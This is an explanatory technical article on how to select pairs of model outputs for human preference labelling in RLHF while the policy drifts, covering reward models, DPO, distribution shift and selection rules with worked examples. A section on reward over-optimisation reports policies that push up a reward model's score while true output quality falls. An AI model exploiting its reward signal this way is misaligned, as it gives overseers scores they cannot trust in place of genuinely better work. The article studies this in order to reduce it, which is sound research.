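# Choosing which policy outputs to send for human preference labels while the policy is still changing

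## What is being chosen, and why does the set of choices keep changing?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as summarising an article or making a simulated robot do a backflip. A person, the labeller, looks at a pair of outputs, called a query, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that scores any output. They then train the original system, called the policy, towards outputs with high scores.

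Human preference labels are expensive. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work. A policy can generate far more pairs of outputs than people can compare, so someone has to choose which pairs to label. The simplest method, random selection, draws pairs uniformly from the candidate pool, which is all the outputs available at that moment. A selection rule is a procedure for choosing pairs, usually intended to make each label more informative than it would be under random selection.

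This problem is unusual because the policy being trained generates the pool of outputs to choose from. Training changes the policy, so the pool late in training can be quite different from the pool at the start. This change is called drift.

### One round of training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in its environment and learned to raise its predicted reward. In the second, a human contractor compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behaviour. The third kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Contractors took three to five seconds per query on average, and each experiment took 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time.

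A language model's outputs are written responses to a prompt. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the labeller prefers the second answer.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a loop that Google DeepMind ran in small steps, with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model as the policy. One round goes as follows:

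1. The policy takes 64 prompts and generates 16 responses to each. It samples every token (a word or piece of a word) from its five likeliest options, which makes the responses vary.
2. A selection rule picks two of the 16 responses to each prompt.
3. A labeller chooses the better response in each pair, which gives 64 new labels.
4. The reward model updates on those labels.
5. The policy updates on the reward model's scores. Responses that score above their partners become more probable, and the others less so. This step also uses pairs that no labeller has seen, including pairs from a further 64 prompts.
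6. The updated policy moves on to the next prompts, and its responses differ from those the old policy would have given.

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the labeller sees one of them. The other 119 are not candidates in the next round, because that round uses new prompts and a slightly different policy.

### From choices to scores, and from scores to a policy

A label records only which output won. To turn wins into scores, most work on RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output y has a hidden reward r(x, y) for a prompt x, and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

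P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, because adding 10 to every response's reward leaves every prediction the same. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, since people make some mistakes even when the better option is obvious. With that adjustment, the probability for a gap of 1 falls to 0.71, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap.

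Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible. Writing y⁺ for the winner, y⁻ for the loser and φ for the reward model's parameters, the loss to minimise is

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻))]

where E is the average over the labelled pairs. Suppose the model scored the eventual winner one point above the loser. The loss on that pair is 0.31. Had it scored the winner one point below, the loss would be 1.31, and the push to correct the gap would be 2.7 times as strong. A label that the model had already predicted with 95% confidence barely moves it. This is the basic reason to expect that some queries are worth more than others.

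The policy π then trains to maximise

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model π_ref, usually the policy before RLHF. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Asghari and colleagues instead penalise distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters, so their reference point moves with the policy.

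The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference model with each output's probability reweighted according to its reward.

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to remove the separate reward model. Rearranged, it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

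r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)))]

DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels. The quantity β log(π / π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, which is high for outputs that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Selection rules can use this implicit reward in place of a reward model's score.

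### When the labels arrive

How much drift matters depends on when people do the labelling. Asghari and colleagues distinguish three schedules. In offline collection, the starting policy generates every response, and labellers compare them all before training begins. In periodic collection, labelling happens in a few large rounds. After each round of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, Asghari and colleagues train a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting point on everything collected so far. The new policy then generates the responses for the next round. In online collection, the reward model and the policy both update after every batch of 64 labels, so the responses are always on-policy, meaning that the current policy generated them.

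Most existing RLHF systems collect their preference data offline, meaning once and from policies that do not change, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes the use of offline data in DPO to the cost and delay of getting answers from people.

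The best-documented periodic collection with human labellers is Anthropic's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers new models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. They called this "online" training, but noted that the term usually means continuing to train the same model, whereas they trained a new one each time. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, found no agreed definition of the term. It counts RLHF as online whenever a reward model scores outputs during training, even if no person labels anything new. A paper that claims to study online learning therefore may not have collected new human labels as its policy changed.

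### How a label changes the next question

Machine-learning researchers call the old problem of choosing what to label active learning. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates it with 400 points from two overlapping classes. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points reached 70% accuracy, while one trained on 30 points chosen because its predictions for them were least certain reached 90%. In the standard version, the learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled items, and that pool is usually closed. Labelling an item moves it to the labelled set but doesn't otherwise change the pool, so the learner can skip an item and still choose it later.

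Gleave and Irving tested data selection for language reward models on a fixed pool of 92,858 existing comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They warned that this design might understate how much selection can help, since newly written summaries could make more informative pairs than any in the pool.

When a policy supplies the pool, a label also affects which comparisons are available later. Suppose a policy has only two answers to a prompt, A and B, and at first gives each half the time. Two samples then differ half the time, giving a labeller a chance to compare A with B. Now suppose the labels lead the reward model to score A one point above B. With β at 0.5, the exact solution given earlier makes A about 7.4 times as common as B, so the policy gives A 88% of the time and two samples differ only 21% of the time. If the labels were wrong about A, two samples are now less than half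 as likely to provide a comparison that could reveal the error. Real policies have vastly more possible outputs and do not reach the exact optimum between batches, but the mechanism is the same.

Bai and colleagues saw signs of this at full scale. Their final reward model matched the crowdworkers' choice on 74% of pairs from their earliest models, 70% of pairs from an intermediate stage and 67% of pairs from the RLHF-trained policies. They concluded that better outputs are harder to tell apart. Their pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, so changes in the outputs may not explain the whole drop. Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied, which would narrow the data it could supply, and they deployed several versions at once as a partial remedy.

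A selection rule that works well on the varied pool at the start of training may work less well on the narrower pool later, which is the reason to switch rules during training. Two runs that start with the same policy but use different rules also soon have different pools, so researchers can't compare their choices pair by pair. The fair test is to give both runs the same number of labels and compare the resulting policies.

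### Three separate decisions

"Selection" can refer to three decisions: which prompts to use, how to generate the candidate responses, and which pair of candidates to label.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, use one rule to select prompts and another to select response pairs. In their active method, the policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch. The method keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then sends the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward from those prompts for labelling. Asghari and colleagues select only pairs, taking prompts in random order and leaving prompt selection to future work.

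How to generate the responses is the choice that is easiest to overlook. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes the distribution of the two responses by blending the current policy with the reference model. It leaves the prompts alone and does not select from a pool. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 other language models from 12 families write the candidates instead of the policy, and a selection rule picks a pair. The rule's choices change as the reward model learns from new labels, but the labels do not affect what the 30 models write. The pool is therefore much closer to the closed pool of ordinary active learning, and the results bear only indirectly on selection while the policy is changing.

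When a study reports that a method needs fewer labels, it matters to keep the decisions apart, because a method that labels fresh outputs and also chooses cleverly among them may beat offline training for either reason. Asghari and colleagues separated the two by comparing an online algorithm that chooses a random pair from the 16 responses with another that chooses the pair by a measure of uncertainty.

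### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

Most selection rules choose pairs about which the reward model is uncertain, but uncertainty has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty would shrink with more information. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain, and in preference labels it appears as noise in the labellers' choices. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may give even odds on both questions, but a dictionary settles the word's meaning, while no amount of information settles the coin toss.

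That noise can be large. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A reward model may predict 0.5 for a pair because the two responses are equally good or because it was trained on nothing like them. In the first case, further labels will keep splitting evenly, while in the second, one label could improve the model a good deal. The prediction alone does not distinguish the two cases. Gleave and Irving suspected that this hampers rules that pick the pairs closest to 0.5, since the amount of noise in their data varied widely from pair to pair and such rules tend to pick the noisiest.

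The usual remedy is an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting values, their training data or both. If five models all predict 0.5 for a pair, every model rates the two outputs as equally likely to be preferred. If they predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is still 0.5, but the existing labels apparently aren't enough to determine the preference. The spread of these predictions, or ensemble disagreement, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues chose queries this way in 2017, though they called it a crude approximation.

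Training many copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so language-model researchers often have the copies share most of the network. Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small reward heads to a single nine-billion-parameter body, which adds well under 5% to its size. Each head includes a random component that training never changes, which helps keep the heads from converging on the same answer. It is unclear whether such heads differ enough for their disagreement to indicate errors. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned whole networks from one pretrained model and found that disagreement between them correlated only weakly with the ensemble's errors, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best. They suspected that models with a common origin make the same mistakes.

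### Who answers the queries

Most language-model experiments on this subject use a reward model, a language model or a scripted reward to simulate the human labeller, mainly because of cost. Margatina and Aletras (2023) observe in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that a proper comparison would repeat the whole cycle of training and labelling, with live annotators, for every method tested, which is beyond most academic budgets.

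Researchers working with a closed pool can run experiments without paying for new labels. They take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels and reveal each one on request. This doesn't work when the policy is changing, because it writes new responses that have no stored labels. The experimenter then needs something that can judge any response on demand.

Asghari and colleagues use a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. They chose a model much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be too complex for the policy to represent easily, as human preferences may be. Feng and colleagues use an openly available reward model with eight billion parameters. Melikidze and colleagues use a large language model as a judge, for scale and reproducibility. Christiano and colleagues used human contractors in some runs of their control tasks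 and, in others, a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

These stand-ins differ from people in ways that affect selection. The script makes no errors, so it removes the label noise that can mislead an uncertainty-based rule. The Gemini-based labeller is noisy, but it draws each choice at random from a Bradley-Terry probability, so its noise has exactly the form that the reward model assumes. Margatina and Aletras add that simulation treats every query as equally quick to answer, whereas the cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. A rule that seeks out difficult pairs may therefore need more time per label in practice than in a simulated experiment. Asghari and colleagues also use the same simulator to label the training pairs and to judge the finished policy, so their win rates measure how well the policy has learned that simulator's preferences.

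## Why does a reward model fail on later outputs, and what do fresh labels repair?

A reward model learns from a policy's earlier outputs and then scores the policy's later ones. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs (here, the policy's outputs) changes while the rule that links inputs to correct answers (here, people's preferences) stays the same. For example, people may judge summaries exactly as before, but the policy now writes kinds of summaries that the labelled pairs barely cover.

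Suppose a reward model picks the better output in 90% of pairs of a familiar kind and in 60% of pairs of a new kind. When the new kind makes up 5% of the policy's pairs, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%. If training the policy raises the share of the new kind to 80%, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. The reward model hasn't changed, so a test on pairs from the old policy would still give 88.5%.

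### Why more of the old labels may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can fail on later outputs even with unlimited labels collected before policy training starts. Their argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. The best fit is then a compromise that is most accurate where the labelled outputs are most common.

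Write L_π(φ) for the reward-model loss averaged over pairs from policy π. Let φ₁ be the parameters that minimise the loss on pairs from the starting policy π₁, and φ_t those that minimise it on pairs from the current policy π_t. By definition,

L_{π_t}(φ₁) ≥ L_{π_t}(φ_t)

More labels from π₁ bring the fitted parameters closer to φ₁, but the right parameters for the current policy are φ_t. The estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the right value however much data it uses. The policy gradient, the direction in which training pushes the policy, depends on the reward model's scores, so it is generally inconsistent too. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and updates. The inequality doesn't determine how large the loss is, and the loss could be small if the reward model is flexible enough.

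In at least some experiments, a fixed reward model becomes much less accurate as the policy changes. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons gathered before policy training and then left it fixed. They used text tasks with a known scoring rule, such as fitting as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short answer. On most tasks, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current outputs fell during training, at some points to close to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

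### Over-optimisation

Training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores too highly. At some point the score keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the simulated labeller. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then trained policies against the small models and checked the results with the gold one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

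R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setting. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. By this formula, a policy that moves about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained.

Part of the effect comes from selecting on noise. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average only half of any rise in the score is a rise in true reward. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues saw reversals, so there must also have been another cause, and an obvious candidate is that the reward model fits unfamiliar outputs poorly. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance, although they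 warned that this result could depend on the training settings.

Removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, all between responses from one fixed policy, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. When labels are the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 old labels increases the gain by about 12% (a factor of √(5/4)). The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs has no information about the rewards. Online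 collection breaks this assumption because earlier labels shape the outputs from which later pairs come, so the law does not bound the gain from fresh labels.

### Repairs that need no new labels

If the problem is that old labels cover the wrong outputs, one remedy is to give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. This is importance weighting. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each old pair by

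w = [π_t(y⁺ | x) · π_t(y⁻ | x)] / [π₁(y⁺ | x) · π₁(y⁻ | x)]

If the current policy produces one response in an old pair three times as often as the starting policy did, and the other twice as often, the pair gets a weight of six. With these weights, the average loss over old pairs equals the expected loss over new ones, and the estimate converges to the right target as the number of labels grows.

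With a limited number of labels, large weights cause problems. Suppose the new policy makes each token in two 106-token responses 5% more probable. That pair gets a weight of about 31,000 and can outweigh most of the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the method needs more labels as the new policy moves further from the old one. In their language-model experiments, they therefore made several adjustments, including raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 31,000 into about 1.01. They acknowledge that this brings back some bias.

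The full method alternates between refitting the reward model and training the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each stage it also resets the reference model in the KL penalty to the latest policy. The test task was summarising Reddit posts, with a one-billion-parameter policy and a larger reward model as the simulated labeller. Averaged over three runs, the win rate against reference summaries was 73.6% after three stages, compared with 62.9% under plain PPO.

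The experiment supports the whole procedure better than it supports importance weighting, because it is less clear how much of that gain came from the weights. In a single-run breakdown, plain PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full three-stage method won 71.7%. Moving only the KL reference and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, which is 7.9 points of the full method's 12.1-point gain.

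Another approach derives the missing labels from the policy's own outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first train a seven-billion-parameter policy in the usual way and sample ten responses to each instruction. They group responses that mean the same thing. If the largest group holds at least half of the responses, they label its highest-scoring response the winner and a random response from another group the loser. They train the reward model on these artificial labels and the original 10,000 human or simulated ones, then train a new policy on the reward model's scores. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of user instructions, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human ones.

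The artificial labels agreed with the simulated labeller on only 59% of pairs. The most common answer is not always the best one, and the method cannot detect when it isn't. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, which did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons, including both on summarisation.

A third method, DIAL (Wu and Choudhury, 2025, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*), changes how the reward model represents text. An extra component called a critic estimates how far apart the old and new outputs lie in the network's internal representations. Training adjusts the network both to shrink that distance and to predict the old labels. The hope is that whatever separates good from bad among old outputs will then do so among new ones.

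Most published DIAL results concern shifts other than policy drift, such as from English to Korean. Wu and Choudhury tested it on policy drift in one small experiment, with a two-billion-parameter model and 227 prompts that a chatbot should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" After each pass of PPO, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses without new labels. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts, but they report these results only in a graph. They also note that the network may match the two sets of outputs wrongly, for example by pairing good old responses with bad new ones. Training would not correct this without labels on the new outputs.

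### What fresh labels add

Labeling current outputs addresses the problem directly, even when the pairs are chosen at random. In the earlier example, 1,000 random pairs from the old policy would include about 50 of the new kind, while 1,000 from the later policy would include about 800.

Singhal and colleagues tested this by comparing methods with the same total number of labels. On their four tasks with known scoring rules, some methods used all 2,600 to 5,600 labels at the start, while D2PO used 1,600 at the start and the rest during training. D2PO updates its reward model on each new batch of labels, then uses that model to judge many more pairs for training the policy. Methods with fresh labels reached much higher rewards than methods without them, and D2PO's reward model stayed better than chance and improved during training.

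Some of D2PO's advantage comes from those extra machine-judged pairs. On the word-list task, D2PO needed 100 online labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy trained only on the freshly labelled pairs. Both methods had fresh labels, so freshness can't explain that difference. The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. With a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, D2PO's reward model beat the fixed one by a smaller margin than on the simpler tasks, and scores on a separate chat benchmark showed no consistent pattern.

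In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a simulated labeller compared pairs of its answers, and they trained a new reward model on the results. In the first round, true reward fell below its starting level once the policy moved past a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, this drop no longer occurred, provided each new policy started from the original model.

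One version trained the fourth reward model only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. It had no more labels than the first reward model but also avoided the collapse, so the benefit did not come just from having more data. This version had four runs, while most others had eight. Using all 4,000 comparisons worked even better, though most methods gained little after the third round.

Fresh labels could not always fix a policy that was already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous policy instead of restarting, its outputs became less varied and it failed to recover. This loss of variety is the narrowing of the pool described earlier.

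### When the answers come back late

Fresh labels eventually become outdated. Wolf and colleagues found that in every round, the reward model's scores first moved closer to the labeller's, then diverged again as the policy moved past the outputs the reward model had learned from. In theory, a developer could avoid this by updating the reward model continually. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that updates it at every training step, but the method relies on the model's own signals because people cannot answer that quickly.

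Human labels tend to arrive in rounds, as with Anthropic's roughly weekly updates in 2022. Meta collected preferences at an intermediate stage of training for its Llama 2 models, and Singhal and colleagues remark that developers often choose the timing of such stages ad hoc. For Llama 3, Meta repeated a cycle of sampling, fine-tuning and DPO several times, according to Ackermann and colleagues. Lang and colleagues note that repeated collection makes the whole system harder to tune, and that keeping label quality high over a long period takes a lot of work.

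Staleness depends on how much the policy changes between generating a pair and learning from its label. If training pauses while people label, a week's delay slows the project, but the labels still apply to the current policy's outputs. If training continues, the policy may no longer produce similar outputs by the time the labels arrive.

Delay hurts selection rules more than random selection, because random selection doesn't rely on an estimate of what the reward model doesn't know. Suppose a reward model can't predict whether people like bulleted answers, and a rule picks 200 pairs that would settle the question. In small batches, the first 20 labels might be enough, and the rule could choose the remaining pairs to test something else. In one large round, all 200 pairs go out before any labels come back, and by then the policy may have stopped writing bulleted answers.

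Old labels are still useful. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, a mixture of training pairs from all rounds did slightly better than the same number of pairs from the latest round alone. Labels on outputs the policy has abandoned may help stop it from returning to them. Frequent refitting is not always better. Ackermann and colleagues got better final results with longer stretches of policy training between refits, possibly because each refit also reset another part of the training system that needed time to recover. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows mathematically that collecting preferences closer to the policy's own outputs can reduce the mismatch, but it does not derive how many labels to collect or when.

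### What a selection rule can take credit for

For a fixed number of labels, the improvement from random old pairs to carefully chosen fresh ones splits into two parts:

(fresh, selected) − (old, random) = [(fresh, random) − (old, random)] + [(fresh, selected) − (fresh, random)]

Only the improvement over labeling random fresh pairs can be attributed to the selection rule. In D2PO, Singhal and colleagues found that choosing the pairs whose scores were closest together generally performed about as well as choosing at random, and worse on one of the four tasks. They mention this only briefly and tested just one simple rule, so the result is little evidence about more sophisticated ones. But without the random comparison, the large gains over offline training in the same experiments would have looked like a success for selection.

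The random baseline also needs the same labelling schedule, refits and KL reference as the method under test. In the summarisation experiment, moving the KL reference alone added 7.9 points without any new labels.

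## How do selection rules score a pair of outputs?

A selection rule scores every candidate pair and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the labeller. The rules use different criteria for what makes a pair useful.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to one prompt, and a reward model has three heads that each score every answer:

| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
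| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The heads agree about A, B and D but not about C, which head 1 rates above A and head 2 rates below A. For any pair, head k predicts that the first answer wins with probability p_k = σ(r_k(y₁) − r_k(y₂)), and p̄ is the average of these predictions. Since A and B have identical scores, the six pairs reduce to four cases: A-B, A-C, A-D and C-D.

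### Entropy and reward margin

The simplest rule picks the pair whose winner is hardest to predict. Its score is the predictive entropy, in bits:

H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p̄ is 0.5. The rule takes little compute because it needs only one reward model, which processes each answer once, however many pairs the answers form.

In the example, A-D scores only 0.13 bits because every head gives A a 98% chance of winning. A-B and A-C both score 1 bit because the heads' probabilities for A average 0.5 in each pair. Entropy therefore gives the same score whether the heads agree on a tie, as in A-B, or disagree, as in A-C, where they give A probabilities of 0.12, 0.88 and 0.5.

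The reward margin is the gap between the mean scores, |r̄(y₁) − r̄(y₂)|. With a single reward model, the pair with the smallest margin always has the highest entropy, because the predicted probability depends only on the gap. Some methods pick the pair with the largest margin instead. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) explains that this suits a developer who mainly wants to find outputs with high rewards. In the example, the pairs containing D tie for the largest margin, at 4. The model gives D's opponent at least a 95% chance of being preferred, so the label will usually confirm the prediction.

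### Disagreement between reward heads

Ensemble variance turns ensemble disagreement into a score:

V = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

where K is the number of heads. A-C scores 0.097 and A-B scores zero, so this rule separates the two pairs that entropy could not. C-D scores only 0.003. The heads differ about C there too, but all of them expect C to beat D.

Expected information gain has a similar purpose:

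I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which head was right. Their difference, the gain, is how much the label should be expected to tell us about the heads. For A-B, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For A-C, the first term is also 1 bit but the second is 0.68 bits, so the gain is 0.32 bits.

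Variance and information gain can rank pairs differently. Two heads that predict 0.5 and 0.6 have the same variance as two that predict 0.89 and 0.99, but the information gain is about five times higher in the second case, because a surprising label would be strong evidence against the head that predicts 0.99. Both rules need scores from every head, so they take much more compute than entropy unless the heads share a network.

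An optimistic-gap rule looks for a pair that might have a very clear winner. Melikidze and colleagues give each answer a range of plausible rewards, from r̄ − βs to r̄ + βs, where s is the standard deviation across heads and β sets the width. Their rule picks the pair with the highest value of

σ(r̄(y₁) + βs(y₁) − r̄(y₂) + βs(y₂))

With β at 1, C's reward could be as high as 3.63, a gap of 5.63 over D, so the rule picks C-D. The aim is to give the policy a strong contrast to learn from, even if the reward model learns little. InfoMax uses the same reward ranges but picks the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, so it would compare C with A or B. Thompson sampling uses random draws of the reward instead of these ranges.

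### Fisher information and coverage

The rules so far score each pair separately, which can waste labels in a batch. Selecting two pairs by ensemble variance would give A-C and B-C. Labeling both would be redundant because the reward model doesn't distinguish A from B.

Design-based rules, which come from the statistics of planning experiments, can score the batch as a whole. They describe each answer with a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(y). The features usually come from the reward model's last layer before the score, and the score is a weighted sum of them, r = θ·φ(y). Two features are enough to reproduce the example exactly. Give A and B the features (1, 0), C (1, 1) and D (−1, 0), and give the heads the weights (2, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 0). The heads then disagree only on the second weight.

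Let z be the difference between the two answers' features. The Fisher information in a batch of pairs is

F = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ

The Fisher information matrix F measures how precisely the labels would determine the weights θ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for pairs whose winner is most uncertain, and z zᵀ is larger for pairs whose features differ more. The D-optimal rule that Shen and colleagues recommend picks the batch with the largest determinant of F, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. A batch of A-C and B-C has a determinant of zero because both pairs test only the second feature. The best batch of two combines one of those pairs with a pair containing D.

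A "past-aware" version also counts earlier labels. If M is the information already collected, including a prior, adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z

If M starts as the identity matrix, the second term is 0.25 for A-C, 0.09 for C-D and 0.07 for A-D. A-C comes first, but each label on it reduces what the next one can add. After ten labels on A-C, C-D overtakes it if the estimated rewards haven't changed.

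Diversity or coverage rules leave out p(1 − p) and score pairs only by their features. C-D ranks first from the start because its features differ most, even though its label is easy to predict. Coreset selection, a related method, searches for a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the whole pool.

The computation these rules require depends on the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3, so M would have about 17 million or 151 million entries, respectively. Finding the exact best batch is also impractical because there are too many possible batches to compare. Shen and colleagues approximate it by starting from the whole pool, estimating how much each pair contributes to the determinant, and keeping the pairs that contribute most.

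One study compared eight rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using answers from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. An existing reward model simulated the labeller. The two D-optimal rules produced better reward models from a given number of labels than the others did, and their results varied less over five runs. These two rules did better still with small batches, while the others showed no clear trend with batch size. The pool was a fixed set of 40,000 prompts with ten answers each, and no policy was trained on the resulting reward models, so the experiments did not test the rules on a changing policy.

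Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. This helped in most cases, especially with the entropy rule. It is less clear that people could supply such labels, because a person may have no sensible way to decide whether a recipe or a legal explanation is the better answer. A simulated labeller can compare the two answers' scores, but if its own reward model learned only from comparisons within prompts, nothing in its training data fixed the relative level of scores for different prompts.

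### When the policy stops producing D

The next table collects the scores for the four cases.

| Score | A-B | A-C | A-D | C-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ensemble variance | 0 | 0.097 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Optimistic gap (β = 1) | 0 | 1.63 | 4 | 5.63 |
| Feature difference, zᵀz | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
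| Fisher information, p(1 − p)zᵀz | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Suppose training makes the policy stop producing D, its worst answer. The last two columns disappear, but the remaining pairs keep their scores, because each score depends only on the two answers and the reward model. Shen and colleagues' shortcut is an exception, since it scores each pair against the whole pool.

The optimistic-gap and diversity rules now pick A-C or B-C instead of C-D. Under the largest-margin rule, three pairs tie at zero, so it picks one at random. Variance, information gain and Fisher information still pick a pair that includes C, and entropy still has a one in three chance of picking A-B.

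Losing D also limits what the labels can show, whichever rule picks the pairs. A, B and C have the same value for the first feature, so comparing any two of them gives no information about that feature's weight. If all the heads had that weight wrong and D was actually a good answer, labels from the new pool could not reveal the mistake.

### What the guarantees assume

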